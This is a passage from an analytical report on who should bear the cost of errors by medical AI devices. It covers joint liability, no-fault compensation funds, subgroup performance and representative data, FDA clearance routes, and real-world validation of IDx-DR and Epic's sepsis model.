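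The device missed 33 people, 20 more than normal. If the maker had used better data, only the camera problem would have remained and the device would have missed 18, so the maker could have prevented 15 of the extra misses. The clinic could also have prevented 15 by using the right camera. These figures add up to 30, so there is no natural way to divide the 20 extra misses between them based on causation alone.

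They also leave the patient in a bad position. If fixing a fault never makes the device miss someone it would otherwise have caught, the chance that better data from the maker would have changed her result is 15 in 33, or 45%. The chance that correcting the clinic's fault would have changed it is also 45%. A court that required each defendant's fault to be more likely than not the cause would reject both claims, even though the chance that the two faults together explain her missed diagnosis is 20 in 33, or 61%.

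### Common enterprise liability

David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014), an article about driverless cars, suggests that courts treat the companies behind an autonomous machine as a common enterprise. The companies would be jointly and strictly liable when the machine causes an accident that nobody can trace to a particular party. American regulators had already used the common enterprise idea in consumer protection cases against groups of related companies.

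If the maker and the clinic were jointly liable for the retinal device, the patient would sue them together. She would have to prove that the device cleared her wrongly and that earlier treatment would have saved her sight, but not that anyone was careless or which of them caused the error. She could collect the full sum from either. If the maker had gone bankrupt, the clinic would have to pay all of it, so clinics would have good reason to require makers to carry insurance. The EU's Product Liability Directive also allows joint liability, but only among parties that are each liable under it, and a clinic that merely uses a device normally is not.

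The law would still have to specify which errors qualify for compensation. Paying for every miss would cost $195 per screening in the earlier example. A cheaper rule would compensate only patients like this one, for whom the software, camera and clinic together performed worse than the maker's published figures. She would need evidence about performance in that setting, but would not have to separate the maker's contribution to the shortfall from the clinic's.

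The incentive to test depends on how the members divide the cost of harm. The maker that could spend $350,000 on a study and prevent $480,000 of expected harm would run the study if it bore the whole cost of the harm. If it split that cost equally with its customers, the study would save it only $240,000, so it would be better off skipping it. Both sides would gain if they agreed to split the cost of the study too, at $175,000 each. One maker and one hospital could probably reach such an agreement, but a maker with 300 customers would find it hard.

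In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a new law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly and jointly liable. Operators would include both those who run a system and those who continue to supply its data and support. An operator that had paid the victim could recover money from the others in proportion to their control over the risk. The European Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it later withdrew.

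Dividing the bill between maker and hospital according to what each controlled restores much of the maker's reason to run the study. It also brings back the argument over who controlled what, but the patient no longer has to wait for the outcome. The maker and hospital are better placed than she is to argue this, because they hold the trial results, the purchase records and the equipment. The 20 extra misses from the combined faults would still be hard to apportion, and a court might simply divide them equally, since either party could have prevented the same number.

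### No-fault funds

A compensation fund would spare the patient a lawsuit. The United States has run one for vaccines since 1988. A person who believes that a vaccine injured them files a petition against the government in the US Court of Federal Claims. An official table lists certain injuries and the time within which they must appear. If the claimant's case matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows otherwise. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the awards.

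A fund for autonomous screening could work in much the same way. Its table might include severe retinopathy that a doctor diagnoses within 12 months of a negative result. The patient would submit the result and the later diagnosis and receive a standard payment, without having to show that anyone had chosen bad data or the wrong camera.

Denmark's patient compensation scheme uses another test, which is whether an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. For a retinal device, this would mean asking whether such a specialist would have seen the disease. In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers supplied the correct answers, although from wider photographs than the device used. Most of the people the device missed might therefore qualify, and the fund would then cost nearly as much as one that paid for every miss.

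Standard payments can keep the cost down. In the example of 200,000 people screened, 130 lose their sight after a missed diagnosis. If the fund paid each of them $100,000, the total would be $13 million, or $65 per screening. Patients would receive less than the $300,000 a court might award, but more of them would receive something.

The weakness of such a fund is that, with a flat levy of $65, a maker whose device finds 87% of cases pays no more than one whose device finds 95%. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme has a similar weakness. It covers injuries from medical treatment with money from taxes and levies on earnings, and bars most lawsuits over them, so a hospital does not pay more when more of its patients claim. The American vaccine law also bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective, as the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). A similar rule for medical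 AI would block lawsuits over training data, labels and thresholds, leaving regulators to police those choices. It would also end the court-ordered disclosure through which outsiders might learn about them.

A levy that varied with performance would avoid much of this. A device with 95% sensitivity would miss 1,000 people instead of 2,600, and 50 of those 1,000 would lose their sight. Its maker would owe $25 per screening instead of $65. Over 200,000 screenings, that would save $8 million, enough to fund many $350,000 studies. Hospitals could also pay part of the levy, with a discount for using tested equipment.

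The fund would need an accurate error rate for each device, which claims would not provide because many false negatives never come to light. A levy based on claims would therefore charge too little for devices used on the people with the worst access to care. The fund could instead use part of its income to pay specialists to examine a random sample of people with negative results.

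## Does representative data prevent the errors?

A levy or a lawsuit can make errors expensive, but the maker still has to know how to prevent them. The usual advice is to use representative data, which closely matches the people and conditions in actual use. Researchers have tested that advice by changing the data and observing the effect on errors. Representative data prevents some errors but not others, and few makers publish enough for an outsider to tell which kind a device has.

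### How data produces errors

A learning system is trained to reduce its total error on the training examples. If a group supplies 5% of them, a change that slightly helps the other 95% can reduce the total error even if it makes the system much worse for that group. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), chest X-ray models did worst on patients under 40, who made up between 6% and 32% of three large datasets. The main score exaggerates the gap because it falls when a disease is rare, and most chest diseases are rare in the young. But the balanced error rate, which does not depend on how common a disease is, was also higher for under-represented groups.

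Equipment and location also affect accuracy. The best skin-lesion algorithm in a 2019 competition had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety of real clinics, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, AI systems were 82.9% accurate in the country or city where they were developed and 74.1% accurate elsewhere. Human practitioners in the same comparisons scored 77.3% and 76.3%, so the AI systems outperformed them only where the systems were developed.

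Disease rates also differ between places. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, use a simple inequality to show why this causes errors:

|share flagged − share ill| ≤ 1 − accuracy

If 30% of a group is ill and the system flags only 15%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. A system trained on data from a hospital with few very sick patients can easily make this mistake at a hospital with many.

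Finally, developers often keep the clear cases and drop the awkward ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) used lung scans but excluded every patient with other kinds of pneumonia, so the software only had to tell COVID-19 from a normal lung. That is a reasonable way to study bias, and models routinely score almost perfectly on the task, but a hospital would also need to tell COVID-19 from the pneumonias it resembles.

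### Averages and margins of error

Suppose a device detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it. One group makes up 5% of those people, and the device detects the disease in only 60% of that group. Its rate for the rest is then about 91.6% (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 91.6% ≈ 90%). Raising the group's rate to 91.6% would raise the average by only 1.6 points, so a maker that judges the device by its average has little reason to close the gap.

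Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case that an average allows:

lowest possible group sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of the people who are ill

Walston and colleagues applied a formula for a group's lowest possible sensitivity to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product whose sensitivity averaged 84% across the studies they collected. Women were 47% of the patients. If they were also 47% of the ill, sensitivity among women could be as low as 66%. Walston and colleagues do not claim that it is that low, only that the average does not rule it out. For a group that makes up 5% of the ill and an overall sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives a number below zero, which means that a device could miss every ill person in the group.

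Only a separate measurement in the group can settle the matter. Its 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of people in the group who have the disease. The table shows the margin at a sensitivity of 90%, assuming that a tenth of the group is ill and that the group makes up 5% of all patients.

| Ill people in the group | Margin | Group members to screen | Total to screen in a representative sample |
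|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | 250 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±6 points | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | ±3 points | 4,000 | 80,000 |

As the last column shows, a representative sample contains few members of a small group. A maker that wants to measure performance in that group should recruit more of its members than a representative sample would contain.

The formula is crude for small samples, and with 25 people the upper end of its range exceeds 100%. The Wilson method, which Walston and colleagues use, gives about 72% to 97%. With either method, a claim of "no significant difference between ethnic groups" means little without the number of ill people it is based on. With only 25 ill people in a group, a device with a real 10-point shortfall would usually show no significant difference. Samples this small are common. In *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a heart failure model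 had a sensitivity of 76% in Black patients, with a range of 60% to 91%.

A dataset can be too small to compare software's accuracy for men and women, even though splitting by sex gives two groups of similar size. Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points takes 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. They examined 21 datasets that researchers had used to test commercial tuberculosis software and judged 14 probably too small for this comparison.

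A larger sample does not help if the records are misleading. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of persistent opioid use after surgery that seemed to work much better for Black patients than for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample. The difference shrank once the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. They suspect that unequal access to care and measurement errors made the model look better than it was, so a good score in a small group may also be an artefact of the data.

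### What makers disclose

A hospital can seldom do these calculations for a device it wants to buy. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of the devices. Of those studies, 28.7% reported on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. They did not count how many reported on ethnicity.

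*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Seventeen summaries, about 2.5%, gave separate results by race or ethnicity. Only 31 described the demographics of the study population.

Disclosure has improved since then. Lin and colleagues found some assessment of demographic bias for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% came with figures on patients' sex and 15.5% with figures on race or ethnicity. These demographic figures describe who took part in a study, but not how well the device worked for them.

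Published research rarely supplies the missing subgroup results. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 described the patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 also gave results for those groups, and only 8 did so by race. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results, and sponsorship by a manufacturer made no detectable difference. Manufacturers may have given regulators more data than the public summaries contain, but hospitals cannot see that data when they evaluate a product.

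### What the rules ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the groups on whom deployers will use the system and reflect the places and conditions of use. The maker must document where the data came from, how it prepared and labelled the data, and what it assumed the data measure. It must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The 2024 text lets makers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot detect or correct bias without it. The article does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

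The FDA relies mainly on guidance, which does not bind makers. In 2021 it issued principles of good machine learning practice with the British and Canadian regulators, under which study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. In its more specific draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks makers to describe the make-up of their training and test data and to report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity.

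*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents voluntary recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project, for people who publish health data and people who build systems from it. Under these recommendations, publishers should state who is in a dataset, who is missing and why. Developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm, report how the system performs for each, and say where there is too little data to tell.

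None of these texts sets a minimum number of patients for each group or a largest acceptable gap between groups. Harmonised technical standards could supply these figures for Europe, but Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* that none yet exist for AI medical devices. They list data quality and bias among the areas where the lack is most noticeable. Some companies instead use FDA guidance to help them follow the European rules. A maker could therefore meet a reasonable reading of "sufficiently representative" with 25 ill patients from a group and still not know whether the device works for that group.

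### Experiments that changed the data

A system may do worse on a small group for reasons unrelated to the group's size. To test whether size is the cause, researchers have to change the mix of training data while keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its training set contained no older patients or only older patients. A skin-lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set had no images from that source.

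Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network represents each image, as a long list of numbers that it computes before classifying the image. If an old and a young patient with the same disease produce similar lists, whatever the network learns from one applies to the other, and the mix of ages in the training data hardly matters. If two sources of images produce distinct lists, the network needs examples of both. The researchers proved a limited version of this claim, for retraining that changes only the network's last layer. They also tested whether the groups that gain most from extra data are those that began with few examples, poor results or an uneven balance of ill and healthy people. None of these more familiar explanations reliably predicted which groups would gain. However, all the models had already trained on a random sample that included both groups, so the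 experiment provides little evidence about groups missing from the training data.

Tan and colleagues tested a more realistic option for a maker, adding data from other hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and repeated this across 12 hospitals. For Black patients, the best choice of additional hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably help that group. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but accuracy for patients in the "Other" category fell almost every time.

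Some of this volatility is probably noise. Each test set had 400 patients, and at that hospital only about 20 would be in the "Other" category. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions cut its accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the dataset contained only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions, so the change amounts to less than one person. The experiment is stronger evidence that extra data does not reliably help than that it does harm.

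The additions that helped tended to bring the share of patients the model flagged closer to the share who had the outcome. Part of that pattern follows from the inequality above, but a maker can still use it as a practical check before buying another hospital's records.

Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a more tightly controlled test in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*. They matched 32 Black and 32 White men by age and prostate size, all imaged on the same scanner. They then trained software to outline the prostate, using five different racial mixes of patients. An equal mix gave the best results for both groups on most measures. The gap between the groups narrowed as the share of Black patients rose, but only by about 0.006 for every 25 percentage points, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. Each model was trained on only 24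 men, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

When scans from real patients are scarce, a maker can generate artificial ones. Ibrahim and colleagues scored their COVID-19 models on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all the real scans averaged 0.78 across ten groups defined by age and sex, but scored only 0.17 in the worst group. A model trained on a balanced subset of the real scans averaged 0.73 and scored 0.20 in the worst group. A model trained first on 40,000 artificial scans, spread evenly across the groups, and then on 1% of the real scans averaged 0.83 and scored 0.52 in the worst group.

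That result is weaker than it looks, because the program that produced the artificial scans had itself learned from 62,829 real ones, so the method relied on more than 1% of the data. The real scans also seem to have included most or all of the test set, so the artificial images may have carried information about the test into the training. Evidence from chest X-rays suggests a smaller benefit. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, training first on artificial images reduced the gap in missed disease between the best- and worst-served groups by 19.3% on average, leaving about four-fifths of it.

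### Gains that vanish at a new hospital

All these gains were measured on data close to the training data, but a maker also sells to hospitals whose data it has never seen. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from Boston. One ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Rebalancing the data narrowed such gaps in some cases, and techniques that discourage a model from relying on age, sex or race could close them with little loss of overall accuracy.

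Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other places. They compared 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably than fairness.

The likely reason is that a network can infer a patient's age, sex or race from an X-ray and use it as a clue to disease. The reliability of that clue depends on who is ill at each hospital, so a correction tuned to patients in Boston may be wrong for patients in Hanoi. Models that retained less demographic information tended to stay fairer in new places.

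Retraining a model on local patients does not always correct its errors. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that a model predicting prolonged opioid use lost accuracy in the US veterans' health system, where such use was more common, and that gaps between groups remained after retraining.

The gain from better data can persist when software is used in a new setting. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) found that artificial images of under-represented groups could improve fairness even under changed conditions. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes work by Daneshjou and colleagues, who found that dermatology software did worse on darker skin and that further training on diverse images reduced the gap. But a maker has to show that the gain persists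 in each new setting. Using a nationally representative dataset is not enough to show this, because hardly any single clinic has the nation's mix of patients.

### When the label is at fault

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), researchers varied the share of women in the training data for software that detects disease on chest X-rays. Whatever the share, the software was better at detecting collapsed lungs in men on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, and better at detecting them in women on another dataset, CheXpert.

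Chest drains may explain both results. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so software can learn to look for the drain instead of the disease. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), in the first dataset 49.5% of men's images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain, compared with 42.8% of women's, which would make the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with a collapsed lung. Among people without one, drains were more common in men (23.0% against 14.7%), which would produce more false alarms in men. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. Adding images of women with drains would not help. The patients who most need the software have not been treated yet, so its maker needs images of untreated patients, which may be harder to collect than images of women.

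The best-known fault of this type is using healthcare cost as a stand-in for illness, which Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019. No amount of sampling could have fixed it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a health system spends $10,000 a year on each White patient with certain illnesses and $7,000 on each equally ill Black patient, and gives extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. A model trained on a representative sample learns both figures correctly, so the White patients get extra care and the Black patients do not. Doubling the number of Black patients in the sample only makes the $7,000 estimate more precise.

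According to *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, correcting the bias raised the share of Black patients among those identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The remedy was to stop using cost as a measure of need. An auditor who checked only whether the sample matched the population would have passed the algorithm. In principle, Article 10 covers this kind of fault because it requires the maker to state what the data are supposed to measure, but that helps only if someone asks whether cost measures illness.

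### Which errors better data can prevent

More examples of a group are most likely to help when the group's images differ from the other training images and are correctly labelled, as with a new source of skin images. A maker can test for this before it recruits more people for the training set, by removing some of the group's existing examples, retraining the system and measuring the errors again. If errors in the group rise, further examples will probably reduce them. If errors don't change, the money is better spent on checking the labels or looking for shortcuts such as chest drains. The test set must include enough ill people from the group to detect a change, so the maker may have to recruit for the test set before it can decide about the training set.

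A clinic with unusual disease rates needs its own data and perhaps its own threshold. If its patients or equipment later change, the original data will no longer represent them, and only checks during use can reveal the mismatch.

Even perfect training data would not prevent some errors, because the system's input lacks the information needed to avoid them. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, experts could see some patients' retinal swelling on a scan but not in photographs. More photographs, however representative, would probably do little for those patients. They needed a different examination, and the choice to screen with photographs came before any choice about whose photographs to collect.

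## Does testing before release catch the errors?

Participants in the IDx-DR trial had a scan as well as photographs, and without the scan the trial could not have shown that photographs miss some retinal swelling. In an earlier laboratory test, where a nearly identical version of the software reached 97% sensitivity, experts had determined the correct answers from the same photographs that the software analysed. If swelling did not show in a photograph, both the experts and the software could miss it, and the software's miss would not count as an error. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one reason why sensitivity was ten percentage points lower in the trial. They add that newly trained clinic staff took the photographs for the software, and that enrolling patients in advance reduced bias from case selection.

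### What each kind of test can reveal

Developers usually start by testing the finished system on data they set aside before training. They can then test it on stored data from another hospital. In silent running, the system processes real patients' data as it arrives, but nobody sees or acts on its output. A prospective study enrols new patients, and in a good one specialists also examine the people the system clears. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which patients or clinics get the system, then compare what happens to the two groups.

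| Test | Errors it can bring to light | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data | The system has memorised its training examples | Wrong labels, reliance on one site's habits |
| Another site's data | The system depends on one site's patients or equipment | Bad photographs, late or missing inputs |
| Silent running | Inputs arrive late or not at all, the threshold does not suit the site | Disease that nobody at the site diagnoses, staff who misuse the output |
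| Prospective study | The system misses disease that specialists can find, staff cannot get usable images | Correct results that do patients no good |
| Randomised trial | Patients fare no better with the system than without it | Rare errors, errors in small groups |

The order holds only if the tests grade the system against equally accurate answers. A hospital that runs a system silently and grades it against its own billing codes will learn less about missed disease than a maker that pays specialists to re-read stored scans. A later test also doesn't make an earlier one unnecessary, because a maker can assemble hundreds of stored cases from a small ethnic group, while a randomised trial would recruit very few people from it.

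### Clearance without new patients

Makers can often reach the US market without going past the second row of the table. Nearly all AI devices get there through the 510(k) route. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that makers of high-risk devices must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, whereas a maker using the 510(k) route must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. IDx-DR had no predicate in 2018, so it went through a third route, De Novo, for novel devices of low to moderate risk.

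The FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023) explains how the FDA compares a new device with an older one, the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this, and the law then discourages the FDA from asking for more, because the agency must choose the least burdensome way of establishing equivalence. The draft lists four situations that may call for clinical data: a change in the patients or conditions the device is for, a change in technology, laboratory tests that cannot establish equivalence, and a newly discovered risk in the predicate. Even then, the maker may be able to use existing medical records.

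Equivalence is a reasonable test for a new syringe but a weaker one for software that learns, because two programs with the same purpose and average sensitivity can miss different people if they learned from different data. Small losses can also add up. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, five successive clearances could lower sensitivity by ten points. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) warns that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, since many predicates lack rigorous validation themselves.

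The route allowed a later version of IDx-DR to be tested on stored data. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the FDA's 2022 summary of the update, which replaced the part of the software that judges image quality. Digital Diagnostics ran the old and new versions on data from 850 participants in the 2018 trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% with the new version and 87.4% with the old, while the share of people who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. This was a sensible way to check that the new version reads old photographs about as well. But staff retake photographs when the software rejects them, and a test on stored photographs cannot show how staff would respond to the new version's feedback.

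Rules for particular kinds of device can demand more. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, makers of retinal diagnostic software must provide clinical performance data that reflect the expected conditions of use and show how results vary with the user and the camera. AEYE-DS received 510(k) clearance in 2022 with a clinical study of 531 people, in which it reached 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that Digital Diagnostics enrolled new patients at eight primary care sites when it paired its system with a cheaper handheld camera. Under the eCFR, makers of some radiology software must use a test dataset with enough cases from important groups of patients, but the dataset can consist of stored images. A hospital therefore cannot tell from clearance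 alone whether the maker tested a device on new patients.

### The 2018 retinal trial

The trial behind IDx-DR's authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers locked the software before the trial began. Existing staff at the sites operated the system, and expert photographers took wide-field pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's images. The researchers recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease.

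Of the 819 people with both a result from the software and a complete expert reading, 198 had the disease. The software flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could still be somewhat below the target.

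The severity of the missed cases matters as much as their number. The software flagged everyone in the more advanced stages of retinopathy, including all 16 people with the most severe form. The 25 people it missed had less advanced disease, which another screening a year later might catch in time. However, one of them had swelling that readers judged clinically significant. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, but they suggest that the examination the software replaced also missed cases.

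The software could not read the photographs of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. If a clinic sends such people home, the system has found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic refers them all, 183 of the 208 reach a specialist, or 88%. Another 40 people had no complete expert reading. In the worst case, if the experts had disagreed with the software on all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

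The researchers found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. With 198 ill participants in all, they could easily have missed a difference that mattered.

### The same software in other clinics

Unreadable photographs were a much bigger problem in later use than in the trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, followed 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital between February 2020 and November 2021. Staff could not obtain photographs from 10.5% of them, and the software could not analyse the photographs of another 26.1%. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% in the trial.

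The hospital did not use the system as the US labelling describes. Staff gave no drops to widen the pupils, although nearly a quarter of participants in the trial had needed them. Staff also could not retake photographs once the software had rejected them, and they used a second model of camera for some patients. The figures therefore reflect how the device performs with shortcuts that a busy clinic might take, not how it performs when used as instructed.

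Hunfeld and colleagues also found that patients who received a result were 46 years old on average, while those with unusable photographs were 61 and those with no photographs 64. Staff failed to get photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, so the people in most danger were especially likely to leave without a result. The photographer's skill also affected how many photographs were usable. A medical student produced unusable photographs for 46.9% of patients on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months. A single validation study with well-practised staff would not reveal this variation.

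When the software did give a grade, it agreed with an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of cases, overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%. Agreeing on four grades is harder than agreeing on whether to refer someone, so these numbers do not contradict the trial. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimation safe for the patient, but it uses up specialists' appointments that other patients may need.

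*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reported more reassuring results. IDx-DR could not read the photographs of 209 of 1,350 patients. It found no retinopathy in 795 others, and two retinal specialists agreed in every case. However, the specialists graded the same images as the software, so they too could have missed swelling that only a scan would show.

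Changing the answer key can affect a test's result more than most changes to the software would. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the same IDx-DR software, tested on the same photographs, had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. A buyer who sees only one of these figures does not know how much it depends on someone's choice of criteria.

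Other retinal systems also vary in how many cases they find. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt found 95.7% of referable cases in 30,405 English screening episodes. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that another system, at a community health centre in India, found 78.9% of referable cases but only 26.5% of those with macular swelling. Only 34 eyes had the swelling, so the 26.5% figure is imprecise, but even a much higher one would be poor for a system working without a reviewer.

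### The Epic sepsis model

IDx-DR went through a demanding test before it was sold, but hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had evaluated it adequately. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts clinicians when the score is high. Clinicians still decide on treatment and watch for sepsis themselves, so the model is not autonomous, but nothing prompts them to look again at a patient it fails to flag.

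*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group its alerts could help most, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases.

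Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. This figure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the difference to the target label. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted.

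Testing on held-back records could not have exposed this fault, because those records would carry the same labels. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis. But the Michigan test needed no new patients and covered less than a year of records, so a hospital with a better definition could have caught the problem by running much the same test silently before switching on the alerts. Nobody had required Epic or its customers to do enough testing before release.

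The Michigan result was not isolated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and reports an average of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside tests have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital could therefore have learned little from any one of these studies about how well the model would work for its own patients.

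Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Its performance scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version in all four systems. But to catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

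The 60% figure also omits some sepsis patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. At Michigan these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of the total. At Emory, 9.8% of cases were excluded, and the equivalent figure is 54%. Much of this difference may depend on how quickly each hospital's laboratory works, which Epic could not have learned from its own data.

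Testing a system that is already in use is also difficult because its alerts can affect the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used, so the alert can make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions without displaying alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them. This problem is easiest to avoid by testing a system before a hospital starts using it.

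### Two studies of recalls

Finding out whether makers that test on patients generally release safer devices requires comparing many products. Two teams have done this by studying recalls, in which a company corrects a product or takes it off the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 events. After the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

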